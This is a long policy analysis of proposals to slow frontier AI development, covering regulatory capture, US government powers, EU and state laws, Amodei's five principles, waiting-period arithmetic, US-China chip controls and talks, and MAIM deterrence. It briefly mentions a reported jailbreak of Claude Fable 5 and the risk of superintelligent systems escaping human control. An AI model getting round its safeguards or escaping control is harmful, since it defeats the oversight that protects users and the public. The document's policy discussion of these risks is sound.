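Companies that are ahead may want rules that keep them there. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators becomes a competitive advantage once the state imposes the same burden on rivals. It casts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as both parties in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists", an alliance between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans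 closed their legal competitors.

The American Conservative says that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with strict rules. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when a company that is winning suggests it.

However, a slowdown by the leaders alone would help smaller companies catch up. A rule that applied only to models above a certain capability level would not restrict start-ups until they reached the frontier. This is a good reply to the claim that pacing must crush newcomers, but a weaker one if the limit also stops them from overtaking the leaders.

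The leaders could also profit from a slowdown without harming any newcomer. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month until its successor is released. A developer that releases a new model every four months makes $3 billion on each, or $0.75 billion a month. If all developers agree to release one only every eight months, and sales hold up because no better model is available, that developer makes $11 billion on each, or almost $1.4 billion a month, while customers wait twice as long for each improvement.

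The danger may still be real even though developers would profit from a limit, but their profit is a strong reason not to let them choose the limit themselves. A government could set it after hearing from independent experts and leave developers free to compete on price. Evaluators who can publish without permission, as METR can at Anthropic, could then report whether the companies were using the extra time for safety work or merely selling old models for longer.

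## What a national government can do, and what holds it back

A government can order every developer in its territory to slow down, which spares them the risk of slowing down alone and the legal risk of agreeing among themselves to do so. The United States leads China by four to eight months, so an American order could delay the frontier by up to that long. Washington has not given one, because it lacks either the power or the will.

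### The means of control

| Means | What a government can do with it | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Forbid anyone to train or release a frontier model without permission | Can stop, slow or steer development |
| Power to block training | Halt a training run, or a developer's own use of a model | Can stop or slow development |
| Power to block release | Keep a finished model off the market | Small, because the developer can still use the model to build the next one |
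| Export law | Forbid foreigners to use a model | Small, unless the developer's own researchers are foreigners |
| Procurement | Buy only from developers that accept its conditions | Steers developers that want the contracts |
| Permits for power and land | Refuse or delay new data centres | Slows the growth of compute, but leaves existing chips running |

Congress has not given any federal agency the first three powers over AI models, so presidents have relied on laws written for other purposes. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supplies, to make developers report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

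A government can also use these means to loosen safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public that week, and offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a limited group. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

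Anthropic wrote that the government had cited "national security authorities" but had given no details of its concern. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The article calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

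The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though Anthropic did not cite a law in its statement. That act exempts export decisions from the usual public consultation and most of the usual court review, which would explain how the department could act in a single afternoon.

Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company said officials described the method only verbally, as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the company replied that the flaws were minor and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. This account comes from the company, which was losing sales, but the government offered no public account of its own.

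The suspension lasted about 18 days. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls without ever explaining them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) attribute the suspension's end to informal negotiations. They add that around the same time, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and dropped that restriction within weeks too.

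The government was able to use one letter, without a vote or a hearing, to take a product away from what Anthropic called hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic was right, an administration that wanted to hold back every new American model already had a way to try.

But the order restricted access to finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. Its ban on access by foreign employees might have slowed development more, since a developer with many foreign researchers can't easily continue if they can't use its best model. Export law is also a poor tool for a lasting slowdown, because a developer that learned to check its customers' nationality could go back to serving Americans.

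Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A rival developer or foreign government could learn very little from the June order about what Washington would do next time.

### What holds Washington back

The administration that suspended Fable 5 has refused to slow AI in general. In September 2026 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press and CBS News reported. This is compatible with the June order, which dealt only with a suspected security problem in one company's models. A general slowdown would hold back the whole American industry while China continued.

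Opponents of regulation most often argue that it would let China get ahead. In August, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, attacked proposals for a body that would test models before release. He said companies would queue for approval as drivers do at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and predicted, "China's gonna win if we do this", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Amodei answers that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States can restrain China in other ways, mainly by restricting its access to chips.

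The economy also depends on AI investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software made up only about 4 percent of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. If that spending had slowed, cheaper credit and electricity would have helped other industries replace some of that growth, but few presidents would willingly risk losing a large part of it.

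Companies and investors spend heavily to influence the rules. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports it. Spending by both sides makes it harder for legislators to agree on any bill.

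Even a willing Congress is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that passing a law can take several years, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to control. Anthropic supported only disclosure rules in 2025 for this reason, but Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

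Some of these obstacles could disappear faster than others. A serious accident might change a president's mind within a week, but the economy becomes more dependent on AI with each year of investment.

### The laws of the European Union and the American states

| Law | In force | Main duties | Strongest sanction | Can it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with full enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Removal from the European market, and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can delay a release in Europe |
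| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No, it mainly adds transparency |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | No, it mainly adds transparency |

The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order its developer to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict or withdraw the model. The strictest duties under the EU's AI Act apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $80 billion would be $2.4 billion.

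However, the act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't simply halt a training run. An American developer could also leave the European market and carry on at home. It would lose many customers by leaving, so the Commission can steer what developers build more easily than it can slow them down.

Under California's SB 53, large developers can face fines for breaking their own published frameworks. This could make a promise to pause enforceable, but the developer may withdraw the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In his review of Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz gives another reason for scepticism, which is that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. A second Californian law, also in force since January 2026, requires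 developers to publish a summary of their training data.

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei groups it with the California and New York acts as transparency legislation, which would mean that it informs the public without slowing AI development. Transparency can still lead to a slowdown later, because reports of dangerous incidents give legislatures better grounds for a stricter law.

Two states nearly went further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed before the act became final.

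The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. A proposed ten-year ban on such regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for powers that go well beyond these laws. His essay lists five principles for a federal law on frontier developers, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) set out in detail:

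1. Risk assessment: a developer assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release. It discloses serious incidents to the public, but may show sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators.
2. Testing and auditing: a government agency, or an organisation it licenses, tests for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block release, training or internal use.
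3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company has to admit them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
4. A speed limit: for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency can extend the wait, and work on safety and security would probably be exempt.
5. Pacing: an agency sets levels of capability and the safeguards that each level requires. It can block the training or use of any model that reaches a level without them.

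The second and fifth principles both let officials block a model, but on different evidence. The second requires them to find that the model presents an unacceptable risk, while the fifth requires only that it is very capable and lacks the required safeguards, even if nobody can show an imminent danger. The fifth gives them a much stronger power, because the danger of a new kind of system is hard to prove in advance. Amodei also considered capping the compute that developers use for new capabilities, but he prefers blocking.

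Earlier in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had asked only for a power to block or deter deployment, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. By November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use too, which affect the pace of AI development far more than release does.

The law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Developers would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

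Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the first two principles have "teeth". The major developers already test their models and publish risk reports, and he doesn't see how a law could require reports that a reluctant company such as Meta or xAI couldn't easily game. The law's effect would depend on how willing the agency was to reject a bad report and halt the work.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

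Amodei compares the speed limit to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction from getting out of control. In AI research, the chain reaction is each model speeding up work on the next.

A developer can keep working during the wait, but only with its older model. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, and the wait lasts *W* days. If the next model needs at least that much work, it arrives later by

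delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 30 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 81 days. The speed limit therefore has little effect until AI does most of the research, when the delay approaches the full 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Under Anthropic's present 14-day rule, six waits would add at most 84 days, which Häggström (2026) finds absurdly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop.

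Six 90-day waits would add about six months in the example where research is 1.5 times as fast, and about sixteen months where it is ten times as fast. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The sixteen-month delay would exceed that lead, so an American law could not achieve the full delay unless China slowed down too. An agency could shorten the waits if Chinese developers got close, but that would give up the safety the waits were meant to provide.

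### The memo from Altman and Brockman

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a rising cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

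Altman and Brockman want developers to share standards so that the more careful ones don't fall behind. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It has decided to publish its progress on perplexity even though the figures are commercially sensitive. If rivals could check the figures, they would have some of the information they need to trust one another.

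The memo has a more ambitious goal than Amodei's essay, because it would limit how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it advances. But it is much vaguer about enforcement, and UA.News notes that it doesn't explain the government's role. Because the cap would be a voluntary agreement between competitors, it would also face the antitrust problem that a federal law avoids.

### Whether regulation would protect the largest companies

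Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. His main argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.025% of revenue from a company with $80 billion in revenue, but half from a start-up with $40 million.

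On 30 November David Sacks gave the example of draft legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, whereas the leading models now take about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as many. California and New York set the line at 10<sup>26</sup>. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he concluded the lower threshold could give better-funded laboratories an edge. In a post quoted by OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he argued that a start-up that merely adapted an open-weight model of that size would presumably face the full set of rules too.

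Amodei denies that he intends to burden small companies and writes that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". That doesn't answer the point about the threshold. After the draft leaked in October, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it, but the changes reportedly concerned the relation between federal and state law.

Sacks's example is a good objection to this draft but a weaker one to regulation in general, because Congress could use the higher threshold or copy California, which imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A capability test, as in Amodei's fifth principle, would also avoid relying on a number that soon goes out of date.

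The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture works this way. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and much of the public distrusts the industry. His argument is more persuasive about a law's main principles than about its technical definitions, which few voters will read.

Sacks also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). A company can slow down on its own without permission, but only a law would bind competitors that don't want to.

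According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's earlier proposal did ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and it limited the blocking power to four kinds of risk. The unexplained order of June 2026 is a strong reason to write such limits into any law, though it also shows that officials can act arbitrarily even without a law.

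Altman and Musk praised Demis Hassabis's proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulatory organisation. Some critics want a public agency with a wider mission. Ramzanali and Lenhart, for example, would prefer Congress to create an expert agency that also enforces competition and protects personal data. Such an agency would be harder for AI developers to dominate, but Congress would probably take longer to agree on it.

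### Bills in Congress

The most restrictive proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar replied to Amodei's November essay that the country "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that is closer to Amodei's second principle. It would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. Amodei has endorsed three bills that would tighten controls on chips, but these are aimed at China and would not slow American developers.

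Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. As Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, Democrats will then control both houses, which may give reintroduced bills a better chance of a vote. Trump could still veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A law to slow AI before the end of his term would therefore need his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

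## The United States and China

Most American officials who refuse to slow AI development say it is because a law slowing American developers would not bind Chinese ones. This argument depends on the assumptions that China is trying to build superintelligence, that the United States would lose a great deal by letting China catch up, and that China would not slow down in return.

### What China is trying to build

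China's official plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan sets no date for superintelligence. That April, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that AI development should focus on applications.

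Other official statements are more ambitious. A 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2023 the Politburo said the country should attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some Chinese companies go further. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

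Specialists disagree about how much priority China gives to AGI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times in August 2025 that China cared less about surpassing human intelligence than about putting existing AI to work. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied the city of Wuhan and concluded that Chinese planners see spreading AI through the economy as a route to AGI. In their account, the planners expect AI to become more general by learning from factories, laboratories and city services.

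Nobody has published good evidence of a Chinese crash programme for superintelligence, and China's roughly 15 percent share of the world's AI computing capacity would make one difficult. But the objection to an American slowdown holds even without such a programme, because Chinese companies that improve their models only to win customers would still overtake an American industry that stood still for long enough. Beijing could also adopt superintelligence as a goal if American developers seemed close to it. The American race would then have helped to create the rival that people cite to justify it.

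### What a slowdown would cost the United States

The United States leads by about four to eight months, going by the better general measurements. How long it could slow down before losing that lead depends on how fast China moves in the meantime. Let *L* be the lead in months of work at normal speed, and let *a* and *c* be the American and Chinese speeds, where 1 is normal. If *c* is greater than *a*, the lead lasts for

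*L* / (*c* − *a*) months

If the American AI industry has a six-month lead and slows to half speed while China keeps its normal speed, China catches up after 12 months. The frontier is then six months behind where it would have been without the slowdown. If something slows China to 80% of its normal speed, the lead lasts 20 months and the frontier ends up 10 months behind. If both work at half speed, the lead never shrinks.

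How much losing the lead would matter depends on where national power comes from. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that earlier industrial revolutions favoured countries that spread a new technology widely over those that invented it first. If AI is similar, a lead of a few months matters little, and a slowdown would do little harm as long as companies could keep using existing models. Such a lead matters far more if the first superintelligence would give the state that has it a decisive advantage, but a state that believes this should also fear losing control of the system, as Katzke and Futerman pointed out.

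The US lead may also help Washington in negotiations. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with Beijing about AI "because we are in the lead", according to *China Economy* (2026). He doubted that the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, the American broadcaster VOA reports. A lead of a few months may be too small to persuade China to accept being second.

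### Whether China would slow down too

China probably wouldn't slow down if the United States did so alone and asked for nothing in return. A trailing state has the most to gain from a rival's pause, as in the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. But this is little evidence of how China would respond to a joint slowdown, which would also hold back the country it is trying to catch.

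Chinese leaders talk about restraint. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition between countries in AI and said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence without working brakes. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and neither Ding nor Xi proposed a limit on how fast anyone develops AI. A country that is behind also has a selfish reason to favour rules that would bind the country ahead.

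China's government can evidently make its companies obey, and has accepted large economic losses for the sake of control. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public. Its campaign against large technology companies from 2020 to 2022 contributed to a fall of more than $1 trillion in their market value. However, the AI rules mostly cover political content and services offered to the public, so they don't show that Beijing would give up capabilities it considers important for national security.

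A freeze at today's levels would leave China permanently behind, so Beijing would probably want something in exchange, such as better access to chips. Neither government has publicly proposed such a trade. Beijing, like Washington, also has reason to doubt that the other side would hold back if it did. A Chinese official could quote Trump, who told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

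### Who supplies the chips

The United States can slow China without its consent because very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment for producing them.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
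| Machines that print the finest patterns | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other factory equipment and materials | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

A factory needs every one of these steps, so any government that controls an irreplaceable supplier can hold up production. The clearest case is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML sells the machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older equipment, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind".

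Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so the United States can forbid a Taiwanese company to supply a Chinese one.

If ASML stopped delivering chipmaking machines, or TSMC stopped delivering chips, the compute of American developers would eventually stop growing too. But Taiwan depends on American arms and ASML on American components, so neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands could easily use its position against Washington's wishes. Taiwan is also the most vulnerable point in the supply chain. In Beijing in May, Xi warned Trump that mishandling the island could push the two countries into "conflict". A war there could also slow AI development, by halting most of the world's supply of AI chips.

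In late 2025 the United States began organising friendly suppliers into a group called Pax Silica, which had 26 signatories by November 2026. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, points out that the group's declaration is not binding. Australia and Singapore signed, and within days both were discussing AI cooperation with Beijing.

China's own leverage comes from minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. Chipmakers need some of these, including gallium. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) describes the two countries' threats as roughly equal, with Trump limiting chips and Xi threatening to withhold minerals. Chinese restrictions on minerals in 2025 led Trump to abandon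 his confrontational approach to China, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Κίνα* (2026). Each side can therefore hurt the other's chip industry, but the minerals give China no direct way to stop computers that are already running.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition, published in the Federal Register, capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

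Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without importing any. The bureau issued a rule restricting this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres linked closely enough to share work count as one.

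The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, xAI's Colossus data centre started with 100,000 H100s in 2024. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model on them and could more easily use them to serve customers.

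Several other provisions make the rule stricter:

- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American companies that report them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.
- Chips that are already in a foreign data centre can fall under the rule if the owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
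- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- A supplier who can't find out who a data centre's customers are must assume the worst, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge licence applications under the rule case by case, so its effect on China depends on how many they grant. The rule also formally repeals a Biden-era rule that would have controlled the export of model weights. Washington now relies more heavily on controlling chips, which are easier to trace than weights.

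China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that the United States had "abused export controls" and that China would take countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the rule on American domestic politics and power struggles between departments. Global Times is a state newspaper, but his view has some support. The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and members of Congress had been accusing the Commerce Department of lax enforcement.

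Beijing could retaliate by reinstating its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was suspended only until late November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Xi's best option was to win over friendly members of Trump's team and not restrict mineral exports. New mineral controls would endanger the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. Xi made no public threat in Shenzhen.

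### Whether chip controls buy time for caution

Supporters of the controls, including Amodei, argue that slowing China gives careful developers more time. The earlier calculation supports them if fewer chips mean slower progress. Liang gave some evidence of this in 2024, when he said DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The controls may also help any later agreement, because a country that can't make enough chips of its own has something to gain by signing.

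Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip supply, which would end its dependence on the United States. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as they try to develop their own, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This suggests that relaxing the controls now may not restore that dependence. It doesn't show that they caused the effort, since China was subsidising its chip industry long before the controls began in 2022.

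Export controls can also make the race more hostile. Georgetown's Sam Bresnick thinks the most realistic aim for talks is to discuss how each country sees the risks. But the American government is cutting off China's supply of chips while it talks to Chinese officials about shared risks. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that an American offer to slow down was another attempt to keep China behind.

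The strongest argument for chip export controls as a means of caution is that they lengthen the American lead, but someone then has to give up some of that lead to make development safer. So far the administration has sought to preserve it. Bessent said in November that American developers must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If both countries keep developing AI as fast as their chips allow, the controls will slow China without making American development any more careful.

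The chip controls also lack a condition that could turn them into leverage. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could escape its trade penalties by making the same cuts as its members, but limiting its own AI development would not entitle China to more chips under the November rule.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On 25 September the White House announced that the two governments would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about AI's risks and benefits, and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue's name is misleading, because the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". According to CBS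 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The announcement did not specify which incidents a government would have to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then a common threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He said one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

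Bessent gave a fuller account in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed to establish the direct channel, and he expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. Nine days later, the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the agreement more cautiously. It reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that the scope of that arrangement was still unclear.

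The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November lasted about an hour. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that, in China's account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and said AI should always remain under human control. The account did not mention chips.

Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Neither side put this in a written statement, according to VOA, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement.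 The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions but is known only from Bessent's description.

It would also be hard to keep in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. A commander under that pressure may approve whatever the AI recommends, in which case a person would be formally involved but the AI would effectively have made the decision.

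### How much of a binding mechanism exists

| Part of a binding mechanism | What the talks had produced by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A promise to hold back | On AI in major military actions only, by Bessent's account |
| A condition that makes each side's restraint depend on the other's | None |
| A way to check | None, though the sides may exchange testing methods |
| A cost for breaking the promise | None |

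None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The talks could slightly influence how AI is used, and exchanging testing methods might later help the two sides agree on what counts as a dangerous model. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Melanie Sisson of Brookings was somewhat more hopeful that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University judges the leaders' agreements by whether they turn into working arrangements that don't need a president to settle every dispute.

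The incident channel has the best chance of passing that test because it requires neither side to give up an advantage, but for the same reason it can't slow anyone down.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Even without an agreement, two states might hold back from pursuing superintelligence if each feared that the other would sabotage its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals have strong reasons to disable the project before it succeeds. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack data centres.

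The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. They want to make this situation more stable by having states say clearly what they would respond to and how they would escalate, and by placing large data centres far from cities. They also recommend keeping AI chips and weights away from terrorists and making the domestic chip supply more secure.

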